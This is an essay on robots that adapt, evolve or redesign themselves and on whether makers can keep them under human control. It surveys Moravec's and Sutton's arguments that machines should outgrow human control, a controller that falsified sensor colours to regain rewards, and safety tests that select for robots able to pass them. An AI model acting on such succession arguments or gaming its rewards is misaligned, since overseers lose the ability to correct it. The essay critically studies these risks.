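Fumiya Iida, a lecturer in mechatronics at the University of Cambridge, has claimed that the makers of evolving robots have nothing to fear. His article, *Is it dangerous to have robots evolving by themselves?*, uses "we" throughout, but he is its only author. The World Economic Forum republished it from The Conversation in December 2015, with a notice that this did not imply endorsement.

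Iida's group built the Cambridge system that bred modular robots. A "mother" robot assembled crawling "children" from one to five plastic cubes with a small motor inside. The best robots of the last generation moved twice as fast as the best of the first, and some had shapes and movements that human engineers probably would not have considered. Iida concluded that these robots "are still, and will always be, within our expected boundaries and control."

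He supports this by saying that engineers build technology piece by piece, by understanding why and how things work. This describes well how his group built the mother robot. It fits the robots it built less well, since he praises the method for producing designs that engineers would not have come up with. His group could still roughly foresee the results, because whatever the mother robot made would consist of at most five cubes and would crawl. They could also intervene, because only the mother robot could build anything.

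The article gives good reasons not to fear the 2015 robots but almost none for the word "always", since it describes one experiment and the word covers all later ones too. Iida says the children are too simple to become mothers, but he sees no reason why this could not change as the technology advances. If it did, switching off the first mother would no longer end reproduction. He also says that self-designing machines would need careful monitoring and control, so people would have to keep working to hold them within bounds.

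Lipson is more guarded, though he wants adaptation at least as much. In *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts 2019), he and his student Robert Kwiatkowski acknowledge that self-awareness in machines "implies some loss of control" and say that people should handle the technology with care. He told Scientific American in 2010 that it was a good idea to think about the law, because the legal implications of machines outside human control were unclear. His remark that Asimov's laws assume a human programmer also exposes a gap in referral, because a rule that a robot must ask before it changes itself does not cover the changes it makes to another robot. A hospital that wanted to keep people involved would need the rule to cover both.

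### Ask first, report later, or ask at the edge

A robot that needs to adapt does not necessarily need to do so without asking a human. Noticing a fault, choosing a remedy and applying it are separate steps, and a human can step in at any of them. Lipson himself says the first step is valuable alone. One of his self-modelling arms could detect damage immediately, well before it had learned to compensate. He also described a model bridge that monitored its own vibrations and could turn on a red light when a joint weakened. The bridge made no repairs, but in simulations it found weak joints much sooner than conventional methods did.

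If a robot asks before every change, a human has a chance to prevent a bad one. This works best when the change can wait and the person can judge it. A night nurse can check that the corridor is empty, but she probably can't tell whether a bent wheel will survive half an hour of driving in reverse.

Reporting a change afterwards causes no delay and suits changes that are easy to undo, but it can't prevent immediate harm, such as a robot knocking over a patient. The report must also include what people need to know, which may be difficult. Lipson and Juan Zagal gave one robot two controllers, the first of which had learned to chase blue dots and avoid red ones. When the researchers reversed the rewards, the second controller altered the incoming sensor data so that red dots looked blue to the first, and blue ones red. A report that the robot was collecting rewards again would have been accurate,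 but it would have omitted that the first controller was now working from false colours.

The third option is for the robot to change freely within a range its makers have tested and to ask only when it would have to leave that range. Perseverance already does something similar with its position. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* explains that the rover's position estimate becomes less certain the further it drives, until people on Earth locate it again. This requires a full exchange of signals, but the rover does not need one at every rock.

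This seems the best of the three for most robots, since the robot rarely asks questions but can still refer decisions to people. One weakness is that the remaining questions are unusual, so the people who receive them have had little practice answering them, as Bainbridge would predict. Another is that the robot can't recognise that it is leaving the range if it has no way to sense the change. Engineers would also have to work out whether separate software can enforce the range.

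The hospital robot's makers could test the slow reverse crawl in advance, with a damaged wheel and with people walking about. The robot could then use it at three in the morning without waking anyone, and leave a report for the technician at seven. If the crawl failed and the robot found an untested way of moving, it would have to stop and ask, and the antibiotic would be late unless someone came to fetch it. Makers could reasonably allow a rover on an empty plain a much wider range of changes, because a bad change there would probably damage only the rover.

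## The case for letting machines outgrow their makers

Lipson and Iida want robots to adapt, but they expect people to keep setting limits. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, expect machines to move beyond human control and think people should welcome it. Both reject the premise that makers should release only machines they can control.

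### Moravec's mind children

Moravec started from a practical complaint much like Lipson's, that robots fail suddenly when something unexpected happens. In Charles Platt's *Superhumanism* (1995), a profile for Wired, Moravec recalls spending most of the 1970s trying to teach a robot to cross a room. By 1979 it succeeded three times out of four, but it took five hours to travel 90 feet. Platt also mentions a hospital linen delivery robot that missed a marker and fell down a flight of stairs.

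Moravec's remedy was to let robots learn on the job. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he predicted four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade. Robots of the 2010s would try several ways of doing each step of a task, while separate programs rewarded fast work and punished collisions. Those of the 2030s would reason like people and design their own successors. He didn't think makers could foresee what even the robots of the 2010s would do. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he wrote that their reward programs would interact in ways "far too entangled to anticipate accurately". His timetable has slipped. He expected robots that could clean bathrooms and repair cars by about 2010, but in 2025 Physical Intelligence was still training robots to fold laundry.

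In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec points out that humans pass on culture as well as genes, and that more and more of this culture is stored in libraries and computers. He argues that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next without any humans. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot* (1999), he calls such machines "ourselves in more potent form" and concludes that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

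Before that, people would enjoy a long retirement. In the 1994 version, robot companies do the work, taxes on the companies support everyone from birth, and human voters write the laws that the companies' software must obey. Humans lose control in space, where failed companies leave behind unsupervised research stations whose machines redesign themselves as they like. Moravec told Platt that such machines would eventually want the Earth too, that humanity would not last long, and that "the takeover will be swift and painless." He considered his forecast at least 50 per cent probable.

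Platt also reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, an emeritus professor of computer science at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" about Moravec's ideas.

### Sutton's four steps

Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to digital intelligence, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation can impose a single plan on humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

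He encourages people to feel proud of this. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, which begin with dust and stars, continue with planets and life, and now reach designed entities. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. He says people will understand how the intelligence of designed machines works, and will therefore be able to change it.

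Self-adapting robots don't fit this history well. An evolved robot is a replicator, and its makers may not understand why it works. Sutton's company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that keep learning from experience, which would also make them harder to understand in advance.

Sutton's confidence about the outcome varies. According to *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), the National University of Singapore's report of his lecture there, he expects the outcome of AI development to be an "unalloyed good". He told Patel that bad outcomes were also possible. In *The future of AI* (2026), he said people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". When an interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* asked whether humans would become irrelevant, he said he didn't think so at all. The succession he imagines may therefore leave people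 with more to do than the retirement Moravec imagines for them.

Patel accepted all four steps, but they are open to question. The first depends on politics, which Sutton is trying to influence. He told his audience in Singapore that many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control, and that people must resist them. If succession were inevitable, he would have no need to worry about people trying to prevent it. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion in Toronto where the speakers, including Sutton, agreed that technical progress has suffered unforeseen downturns and that individual decisions can matter. Even if all four steps are correct, they predict succession without showing that it would be good or that people should not try to delay it, as they do death.

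### The dinosaurs' parliament

Will Wright's question in Scientific American about dinosaurs legislating against mammals is the shortest version of the evolutionary argument. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution has repeatedly replaced dominant species with others, and humans exist because it did.
2. Machines that improve themselves would be the next replacement.
3. These machines would be humanity's descendants and would carry on what is valuable about it.
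4. So makers do no wrong by letting such machines outgrow them.

The history of evolution alone cannot support this conclusion. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, including parasites. Moravec expected parasites among his free machines in space, and thought that any machine that fell behind its neighbours was likely to be eaten.

The dinosaurs are also an awkward example. Most mammals stayed small until an asteroid impact wiped out nearly all the dinosaurs, so mammals didn't take over by outgrowing them. The dinosaurs also didn't build the mammals, and if they had been able to choose, they would have had an excellent reason to reject their own extinction.

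A better version of the argument appeals to consistency. People benefited from earlier replacements, so it may seem selfish to block the next one. Sutton told Patel that people should avoid feeling entitled because they were here first. But people can be glad of an outcome without having to repeat what caused it. Someone whose grandparents met because of a war can be glad to be alive and still try to prevent wars.

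In *Mind Children*, Moravec distinguished humans from the dinosaurs. He wrote that people came from a process that is blind to the future, but that they now have "partial sight" and can guide what happens next. He wanted them to steer towards machines that see further. But people could also choose another direction, so they need some reason besides evolution to choose this one.

How peaceful a replacement would be is also uncertain. At the Toronto discussion, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, said history had virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. The dodo is one counterexample. Sailors and the animals they brought wiped it out within about a century of finding it, although nobody intended to.

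### Choosing a child's aims

Moravec told Platt that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them. But children are people, and in his forecast there are eventually no people left, except perhaps in simulations that the machines run because they are interested in history.

Parents who let a grown child go respect aims that the child has formed for itself. A robot's maker can choose the robot's aims, and Moravec relied on this when he wanted robots to obey. He wrote in 1994 that enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance, "but a robot can be constructed to enjoy the role." He had few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in bondage. A parent who designed a child to enjoy servitude would be doing something much worse than raising a child strictly.

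A maker who has chosen a robot's aims can't disown the results as easily as a parent can disown a grown child's decisions. If a hospital robot hurries past patients because its maker rewarded speed, the maker can't excuse this by saying that the robot made its own decision.

The comparison might work better for robots whose aims change through learning or evolution, but there is less reason to expect those robots to carry on what people value. The bookseller Blackwell's synopsis of *Robot* quotes Moravec as saying that the machines will "share our goals and values". Yet he also expected the free machines to revise their basic principles from time to time, and selection to determine which versions lasted. He thought decency would survive because very long-lived machines need good reputations to trade with one another. That would give them a reason to treat each other well, but perhaps not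 humans, who would have little to trade.

Sutton makes a weaker claim about kinship, telling Patel that people can choose whether to regard the machines as their offspring or be horrified by them. But if this is a choice, an appeal to kinship can't persuade anyone who chooses the other way. Patel also said that kinship would not be enough, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of them.

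Patel suggested treating AI as sensible parents treat children. They don't plan a child's career, but they do try to teach it to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education. This seems the most useful form of the comparison, and makers would have to do a lot to follow it. Parents find out gradually how a child has turned out, while it is still too small to do much damage, but a maker would have to test the robot before letting it go and check it again as it changed.

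### Someone home, and something worth caring about

Machines might replace people and keep the libraries, observatories and hospitals running without experiencing anything. Anyone who thinks only experience has value would conclude that nothing worthwhile had survived, but someone who values knowledge and art for their own sake might disagree.

Machines might feel as vividly as people do but care only about turning asteroids into more machines. Such a future could at least benefit the machines themselves, and whether it was good would depend largely on how their lives felt to them. But they would continue nothing that people had worked for, so it would be strange to call them heirs. The argument from descent therefore needs successors that are conscious and care about something worthwhile.

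Moravec sidesteps the question of consciousness. According to Platt, he believes that makers can program a robot to act conscious and claim that it is, and he asks how anyone could prove otherwise. The difficulty of disproving the claim may be a good reason to treat such a robot politely, but it is a poor reason to replace humanity with robots like it. People could correct a mistake about whether one robot is conscious, but nobody would be left to notice the mistake if machines that weren't conscious had replaced everyone.

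He told Platt that the machines would have far more interesting stories than the "same old human soap opera", and asked what life is if not a set of stories. His own enthusiasm also seems to depend on experience, since stories are of little use if nobody enjoys them.

### Who agreed to this?

Platt asked Moravec about the rights of people who don't want this kind of progress. "They'll get used to it!" he answered. He compared himself and others like him to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder, and said that progress is inflicted on people just as natural evolution is. He then gave a more considered answer, saying that the free market would offer people a choice. They could decide whether to buy a cleaning robot, and later whether to upgrade to one that learns, and then to one that claims to be conscious.

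Buying a robot that learns where the furniture is doesn't mean consenting to the end of human rule. The buyer's neighbours haven't agreed to anything, and the patient with the walking frame had no say in whether the hospital bought its robot.

Sutton cares more about consent. He told Patel it was very important that change be voluntary. But if succession is inevitable, nobody can decline it. People who wanted to refuse together would need common rules, and Sutton tends to regard such rules as centralised control. He also pointed out, correctly, that most people already have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, though people usually raise this as a complaint.

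Moravec's 1994 scheme gives the most weight to consent. Humans keep the vote and the Earth, and anyone who wants to become more of a machine than set limits allow must give up legal standing as a human, take a severance payment and leave the planet. Both groups get roughly what they chose. But Moravec forecasts that the arrangement won't last, because the machines in space will eventually come back for the Earth.

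Sutton's side has a strong argument against a permanent ban on successors. By imposing one, people alive now would also be deciding for future generations who had no say, and it isn't obvious what gives them the right. But waiting leaves the decision open, and a completed handover probably couldn't be reversed, so those who want to go ahead should have to make the stronger case.

These arguments give little support for freeing the hospital robot from its makers' control. Rifat reports that Sutton would not give all AI systems the freedom he has in mind, and that self-driving vehicles were among his exceptions. A machine that carries linen around a hospital would presumably be another. Somebody could agree with everything Sutton says about succession and still want the robot to get approval before trying a new way of driving.

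### Does a kill switch need a justification?

Sutton also objects to control on moral grounds. He argued in Toronto that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that people might sometimes regard AI more as citizens than as tools. If he is right, control could wrong the machine, whether or not machines ever replace people.

Eiben and colleagues raise a similar possibility at the end of a paper that is mostly about protecting people from evolving robots. If robots can reproduce, move and consume energy, and come from evolution as well as human design, people may start to see them as a form of life. They may then feel obligations to the robot population like those they feel towards whales, dogs and cats. Using a kill switch might seem more like killing a living being than turning off a machine, and this could limit how far people are willing to control the robots.

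The argument is tentative, and much of it concerns what people may come to feel, which could mislead them. Eiben and colleagues warn in the same paper that robots might evolve endearing features that make people reluctant to switch them off. Being alive is also not enough to earn protection. Bacteria reproduce and evolve, and the hospital's cleaners kill them every night without having to justify it. Most mules cannot reproduce, but it is still wrong to beat one. Mules, dogs and whales seem to matter because they can suffer, and the ability to reproduce is weak evidence of that.

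"Kill switch" can also refer to several acts. Nitschke and Eiben use the term for shutting down the one centre where new robots are built, which would end the robots' evolution without harming existing robots. Switching off a robot is more serious, though it might be more like sleep than death if its body stays intact and somebody saves what it has learned. Destroying the robots and every copy of their code would be the closest to killing.

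If evolved robots had a claim to protection, the emergency switch would be only a small part of the problem. In one scheme that Nitschke and Eiben describe, a factory would test each generation of robots, take it apart, and reuse the materials and components in the next. The makers would have to justify dismantling the robots every time they ran the process, even if nothing went wrong.

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher offers a way to tell which robots have such a claim. Under his theory, ethical behaviourism, people should grant a robot moral status if it consistently behaves in roughly the same ways as a being they already agree has that status. Nobody can observe another creature's feelings directly, so people rely on behaviour to judge animals and each other. Danaher thinks the standard may not be very high and that robots could soon meet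 it. He also suggests that people who create such robots may have a duty to give them good lives.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had already argued for a different approach in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018). She points out that people make both their robots and their systems of ethics. In her view, societies must therefore decide the moral status of robots, because they cannot discover it by studying them. She accepts that people could build machines with moral claims, but thinks it would be undesirable. She concludes that makers are obliged not to build machines to which people would owe moral duties.

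They disagree partly about how much designed behaviour can show. A dog yelps because it is hurt, and nobody designed it to yelp. Moravec's household robot says it is conscious because its makers wanted it to be good company. Danaher does not think an artificial origin disqualifies a robot, but a cry of pain is weaker evidence when the robot's maker can add or remove it. Behaviour that nobody designed or rewarded would be more convincing, and evolved robots are more likely to produce it.

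Bryson's advice is easy to follow for the hospital robot. It needs to detect a bent wheel but doesn't need to show distress, and the night nurse should be able to press the stop button without hesitation. Her advice is harder to follow in robot evolution, where nobody chooses the features of each new robot. The makers would have to check for signs of moral status as they check for danger, without knowing exactly what to look for. If they missed something and a robot began to avoid damage as an injured animal does, it would be too late to decide not to build it, and they would need a test like Danaher's to help them decide whether it was still acceptable to switch it off.

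## The case against robots that change without oversight

Moravec and Sutton look forward to machines outgrowing human control. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought in 1959 that some machines were already escaping it, such as a program that played checkers. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a paper in Science, he rejected the popular idea that machines produce only what people put into them, and that people can therefore always step in and correct them.

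A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as the pieces it has won and how freely its own can move, then picks the move with the highest total. Arthur Samuel's checkers program also reviewed past games and changed the weights to those that best matched winning play. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this training, the program could beat the person who had programmed it. He concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel disputed this in print.

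A programmer who loses to his own checkers program comes to no harm, and he can switch the computer off whenever he likes. Wiener thought other learning machines would be more dangerous because they may act before people can correct them, and they may pursue the purpose people stated instead of the one they meant.

### Correction that comes too late

Wiener accepted that people may be able to understand any machine they build, given enough time. But he worried that the machine may finish its task before they understand it, when their criticism would be too late to prevent harm. He compared this with ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with sound muscles may be unable to stand because he can't sense his body's position. Similarly, a person with a stop button can't use it effectively without knowing when to press it.

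People can't make good use of their power to intervene without some foresight, which is the defence that step 4 of the argument against self-adapting robots was missing. They may not need much foresight, though. A nurse walking beside the hospital robot needs a second or two of warning, which she will usually have if the robot moves slowly.

Even a slow machine can do a lot of damage if nobody knows what it is doing. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner has plenty of time to act, but he goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

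### Getting what you asked for

The factory also did exactly what its owner had asked. Wiener compared such machines to magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener worried most about a learning machine in charge of launching weapons. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to practise on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might destroy the country while winning by those rules.

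The hospital robot could make a smaller mistake of the same kind. If its makers reward it for fast deliveries, it might learn to save time by leaving linen cages in front of a fire door, which they didn't want but hadn't thought to forbid. Learning makes this problem worse because the robot searches for ways to score well, and a wider search is more likely to find one that its makers forgot to rule out.

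Speed and misstated purposes are most dangerous together. People can correct a bad purpose if they notice it in time, and a fast machine does little harm if its purpose is right. Wiener therefore concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He didn't call for a ban, and makers could partly address his concern by building slower robots and checking on them more often.

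He expected the conflict to get worse as machines improved. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together. That may be true, but a robot that carries linen doesn't need to be completely intelligent or completely obedient.

### Engineering at one remove

Robot evolution puts more distance between makers and machines than there is with a checkers machine, whose programmer writes the learning program and can watch one machine use it. The most detailed warning about this second-order engineering is the 2021 paper by Eiben and colleagues. Eiben wrote it with an ecologist and two scholars from philosophy and law, and he wants the work to continue under control. His warning deserves attention because he builds the machines, although he also has some reason to make the technology sound close.

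Makers who don't design the robots themselves have to turn every safety requirement into a rule for the process that produces the robots. Some are easy to convert. For example, the makers can reject any coded design for a robot that would weigh more than 60 kilograms. "Don't frighten the patients" is much harder to convert, because somebody has to invent a test for it.

The large number of failed designs makes this harder still, because each new robot could be harmful. If one design in 1,000 is dangerous and the makers build 2,000 different robots, the chance of at least one dangerous robot is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. Evolved features also tend to gain new uses. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds to fly. A gripper that evolved to lift trays might also be good at opening locked cupboards, which a test of tray-lifting wouldn't reveal.

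The makers of the Autonomous Robot Evolution project would need such tests because of the robots they hope to build. The project's page at the University of York describes robots that work for long periods without direct human oversight and change their form and behaviour "not in error but on purpose".

### Locusts, car tyres and kindly parents

People who dismiss warnings about superintelligent machines often consider such machines impossible or very distant. Eiben and colleagues reply that evolving robots could do significant harm with only animal-level intelligence, because they have bodies and can work together. Individual ants and wasps are not very intelligent, but a colony can do things that no member could do alone. Eiben and colleagues then describe three risks.

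Multiplication means that the robots reproduce so fast that they use up space, energy or raw materials. The paper compares this to a plague of locusts, in which individually harmless insects together cause a famine. If one robot and all its descendants could each build a copy of themselves every month, there would be 2¹² = 4,096 robots after a year and more than 16 million after two.

One objection is that robots can't reproduce like locusts. A locust can make more locusts out of leaves, but a robot needs motors, batteries and a processor that somebody has to manufacture. A population of robots would stop growing when it ran out of parts, which in most places would happen almost immediately. Multiplication would become a serious danger only if robots could make those parts themselves or get a large supply without people noticing.

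Maladaptation means that robots evolve to do their task in a way that harms people. They might dismantle houses for the stone, cut up car tyres for the rubber, or in extreme cases injure people who get in their way. Selection depends only on success at the task, so this is an evolutionary form of Wiener's problem of the misstated purpose. A shortage of motors doesn't prevent it, because a single robot can cut up a tyre.

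Domination is an unusual risk because nobody has to be injured. Robots might become so much cleverer, stronger or more emotionally stable than people that they end up controlling people's lives, as a parent decides where a small child may play. Wiener thought something similar must often have happened in ancient Rome, where a clever Greek slave could run the life of his less intelligent master. Eiben and colleagues count domination as a harm because people would lose some of their autonomy.

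The argument for this risk is the weakest. The risk requires robots far beyond the animal-level ability that the paper says is enough for harm, and the paper doesn't explain how robots bred for work in mines would reach that level. People could also become dependent on very good machines that never evolved.

### Why fixed safeguards wear out

Eiben and colleagues propose three safeguards. The most practical is to let robots reproduce only at one or a few central sites. The staff could count the robots, limit the number built each day, test each one before releasing it, and shut down the site if necessary. Centralisation also prevents production from speeding up as the population grows. A site that builds four robots a day produces 1,460 a year, however many robots already exist. Because each design begins as a computer file, the staff can delete an unsafe design before building it.

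Another safeguard is prediction. Makers can record a robot's movements, messages and sensor readings in far more detail than biologists can record an animal's, and could use the data to simulate where evolution is heading. Proponents admit that nobody can yet do this for robots evolving in the real world, and that some of the behaviour may be unpredictable in principle. They point out that weather forecasts are useful even when details are wrong. But forecasters can check their models against a long record of past weather, and makers have no such record for evolving robots.

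Makers could also build in values, for example by designing robots with no drive to reproduce outside the central site. But if robots inherit these values, evolution can change them like any other inherited trait, so the staff would need to check that each new robot still has them. A method for keeping some features fixed while the rest evolve would help, but the authors list this among the technologies that still need developing.

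The same difficulty affects any safeguard that stays the same for many generations. If a safety test catches most dangerous robots but misses a few, those few survive and reproduce, and their descendants may become more common. Over time, the test selects for robots that pass it, not all of which are safe. This can happen without any robot understanding the test or intending to beat it. Eiben and colleagues consider it very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce outside the central site. They find it more realistic that robots would stop sharing the data that people use to monitor them, and suggest fitting each robot with a recorder like those in aircraft. They expect that makers will have to keep revising their safeguards, as in an arms race.

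Human affection could weaken safeguards in the same way. People respond to big eyes, certain ways of moving and pleasant sounds, and might give an appealing robot extra energy or let it reproduce. Even a slight preference adds up over generations. For example, one delivery robot in ten might chirp, and a hospital might scrap half of the silent robots in each generation but only 40 per cent of the chirping ones, because the staff have grown fond of them. If the survivors' offspring inherit the chirp and replace the scrapped robots, about 41 per cent of the robots will chirp after ten generations and 81 per cent after twenty, even though the chirp does nothing for deliveries. A chirping robot with a dangerous fault would also be more likely to survive than a silent one with the same fault. The hospital could reduce this effect by having someone who never meets the robots decide which to scrap,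 using only the test results.

### Five years into a ten-year forecast

In November 2021, Eiben and colleagues wrote that the first robots to reproduce and evolve autonomously or semi-autonomously would probably arrive within a decade. Nearly half of that time has passed. Including semi-autonomous robots makes the forecast fairly easy to meet, since Iida's mother robot had arguably met it by 2015. Robots that can reproduce and evolve fully autonomously still seem far away.

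*Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026) describes robots that evolved in simulation to pick up objects, hold a hammer and hang from a bar. The researchers then 3D-printed the winning designs and screwed in ready-made motors. They also had to adapt the controllers, which in simulation had received information about the object that the real robots could not sense. The tasks are harder than those of the GOLEM project in 2000, but the order of work is the same.

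Robots that change their own bodies are not much closer to reproducing. According to *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (2026), existing work mostly rearranges a robot's modules or changes what its parts do. The M4 robot, for example, can use the same limbs as wheels, legs, hands or thrusters. *Physical AI* (2026), an October survey, notes that a prominent experiment evolved bodies together with learned control only in simulation, so it does not show that robots in use can redesign their own hardware. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) calls hardware evolution a longer-term target. Its scheme would require a changed body to pass simulation, software and physical safety tests before anyone accepted it.

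The forecast looks doubtful for fully autonomous robots, although Eiben blamed his own project's delay partly on funding, which can change quickly. A late arrival doesn't refute the warning, which was meant to get people thinking before the technology matured, but it does make multiplication a distant problem. Maladaptation could appear much sooner, in a robot that people build by hand after it evolves in simulation.

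### Agents that write their own code

Four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face take a firmer position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). They focus mainly on AI agents, programs that make their own plans to reach a goal in unpredictable surroundings. They argue that risks to people grow as people hand over more control. They divide agents into five levels, and the table adds a rough equivalent for the hospital robot.

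| Level | What the AI model decides | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It labels a picture "wet floor" for the log |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | It switches to a wet-floor setting |
| Tool call | Which function to use, and with what settings | It picks a driving routine and sets its speed |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | It tries stored ways of driving until one works |
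| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes itself a new driving program and uses it |

Mitchell and colleagues object only to the last of five levels, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints that people set in advance. Developers still control what code the agent can reach at the other four levels, but an agent at the last level might create a process that overrides a safety limit.

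They reached this view by collecting statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news reports, sorting them under values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considering how greater autonomy affects each value. They did not count accidents at each level of autonomy, so their conclusion is a careful judgement rather than a measurement. They also say they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, which is in tension with parts of their own analysis, such as their view that more autonomous agents can give more help with less guidance and may find solutions that people would not have foreseen. They are more convincing when they argue that semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

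The definition needs some adjustment for robots. When a robot learns a new controller, it usually changes the numbers inside a neural network, not the program code. Read literally, the definition might never classify an open-ended learning robot as fully autonomous, even if it behaved in ways nobody had imagined. For robots, the important part of the definition is whether the robot can change beyond constraints people have set. Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot stays within its 13,000 stored gaits, so it belongs with the multi-step agents.

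Some risks are worse for robots than for software agents. A software agent that deletes a file may be able to restore it from a backup, but a robot that breaks a patient's hip can't undo the injury. *Physical AI* notes that every attempt a robot makes changes its surroundings, and that automatic resets are not always available. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that actions which are safe separately can be harmful together. For example, two delivery robots may each park safely along opposite walls of a corridor but together leave too little room for a bed to pass. Other risks are lower for robots, because they can't copy themselves to another building in a few seconds and they eventually need to recharge.

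Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. This supports Wiener's point about information, since the people who stopped the response had an independent source and just enough time to check it. But it provides little evidence about self-adaptation, because the danger came from an ordinary error. It supports keeping people involved in decisions of that importance, whether or not the machines learn.

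### Giving up some research

The historian Michael Bess would go further and postpone the most capable machines indefinitely. In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, he imagines a robot with human-level intelligence that keeps looking for ways to improve itself. Each redesign makes it better at the next one, and within weeks nobody recognises it. He thinks a truly autonomous robot would eventually find a way around emergency shutdowns or built-in morals, and that a robot without such autonomy would be much less useful.

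This choice is too stark, because a robot can be useful long before it can rewrite its own morals. Being able to break a rule also doesn't mean wanting to, since people keep promises they could break. The timetable leaves out the time that physical changes take, and a cleverer robot wouldn't get its parts any faster. Bess would also wait until people are completely certain that such machines would do no harm, but even a hospital lift can't meet that standard.

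Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wanted to stop some of the work even earlier. He wrote *Why the future doesn’t need us* (2000) for Wired after reading Kurzweil and Moravec, whose forecasts he found plausible and alarming. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology are dangerous in a way that bombs are not, because their products may copy themselves. He doubted that defences would work and feared that they would be dangerous too. He thought the only realistic alternative was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

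Joy's precedent was biological weapons. The United States unilaterally gave up developing them, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Joy explained that the weapons took enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily, so the country was safer without them. The precedent is less encouraging than he suggested, because the Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran a very large weapons programme. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be difficult. Robotics is mostly commercial, so inspectors would have to look inside private firms. He also wanted scientists to adopt an ethical code and report violations even at personal cost.

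*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published within weeks, called Bill Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. Firms certainly have reasons to resist. Vallor and Bekey point out that human supervisors cost money and work more slowly than machines, so firms face pressure to remove them even from systems that need watching.

Joy's argument also fits robots less well than germs. He feared technologies that need no large facilities or rare materials, because knowledge alone would then be enough to cause a disaster. He contrasted them with nuclear weapons, which were hard to build partly because the materials were hard to get. Evolved robots are somewhere in between, since plastic and small motors are easy to buy, but a site that assembles robots automatically is expensive and difficult to run. Joy also thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 and that it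 would then be "only a small step" to robots that make evolved copies of themselves, but the work of 2026 suggests the step is large.

Avoiding such robots also has drawbacks. Vallor and Bekey imagine a robot medic, already well trained in simulation, that can improve further only by treating real earthquake victims. Forbidding this protects those victims from the robot's mistakes, but it may deprive later ones of a much better medic. A ban on research would also limit what people can learn. Eiben and colleagues want to use evolving robots to test theories about evolution, and they think understanding evolution better could help people control the robots. Joy would answer that some knowledge is too dangerous to have, because nobody can take it back once it is out.

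Some limits on self-adapting robots would do more harm than others. Stopping all robots from learning in use would do the most harm in driving and medicine, where human mistakes already kill people. By contrast, nobody yet depends on a robot that can reproduce without supervision. Governments could ban reproduction outside approved sites now, while there is no industry to object, and researchers could continue evolving robots at those sites. The ban would still allow the hospital robot to find a new way of driving on a bent wheel.

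## Does unforeseen behaviour mean that control is lost?

Bringsjord and others deny that a robot can escape human control by changing itself. They argue that a machine only carries out what people put into it. The mathematician Ada Lovelace expressed this idea in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

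Alan Turing wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines frequently took him by surprise, largely because he hadn't done enough calculation to know what to expect. He thought people wrongly assume that knowing a fact means seeing everything that follows from it. A chess player, for example, knows all the rules but still can't say who will win. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would know little about what went on inside it but could still predict its behaviour to some extent.

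Lovelace and Turing can both be right, since people may give a machine all its orders without knowing everything they have ordered.

### Samuel's answer to Wiener

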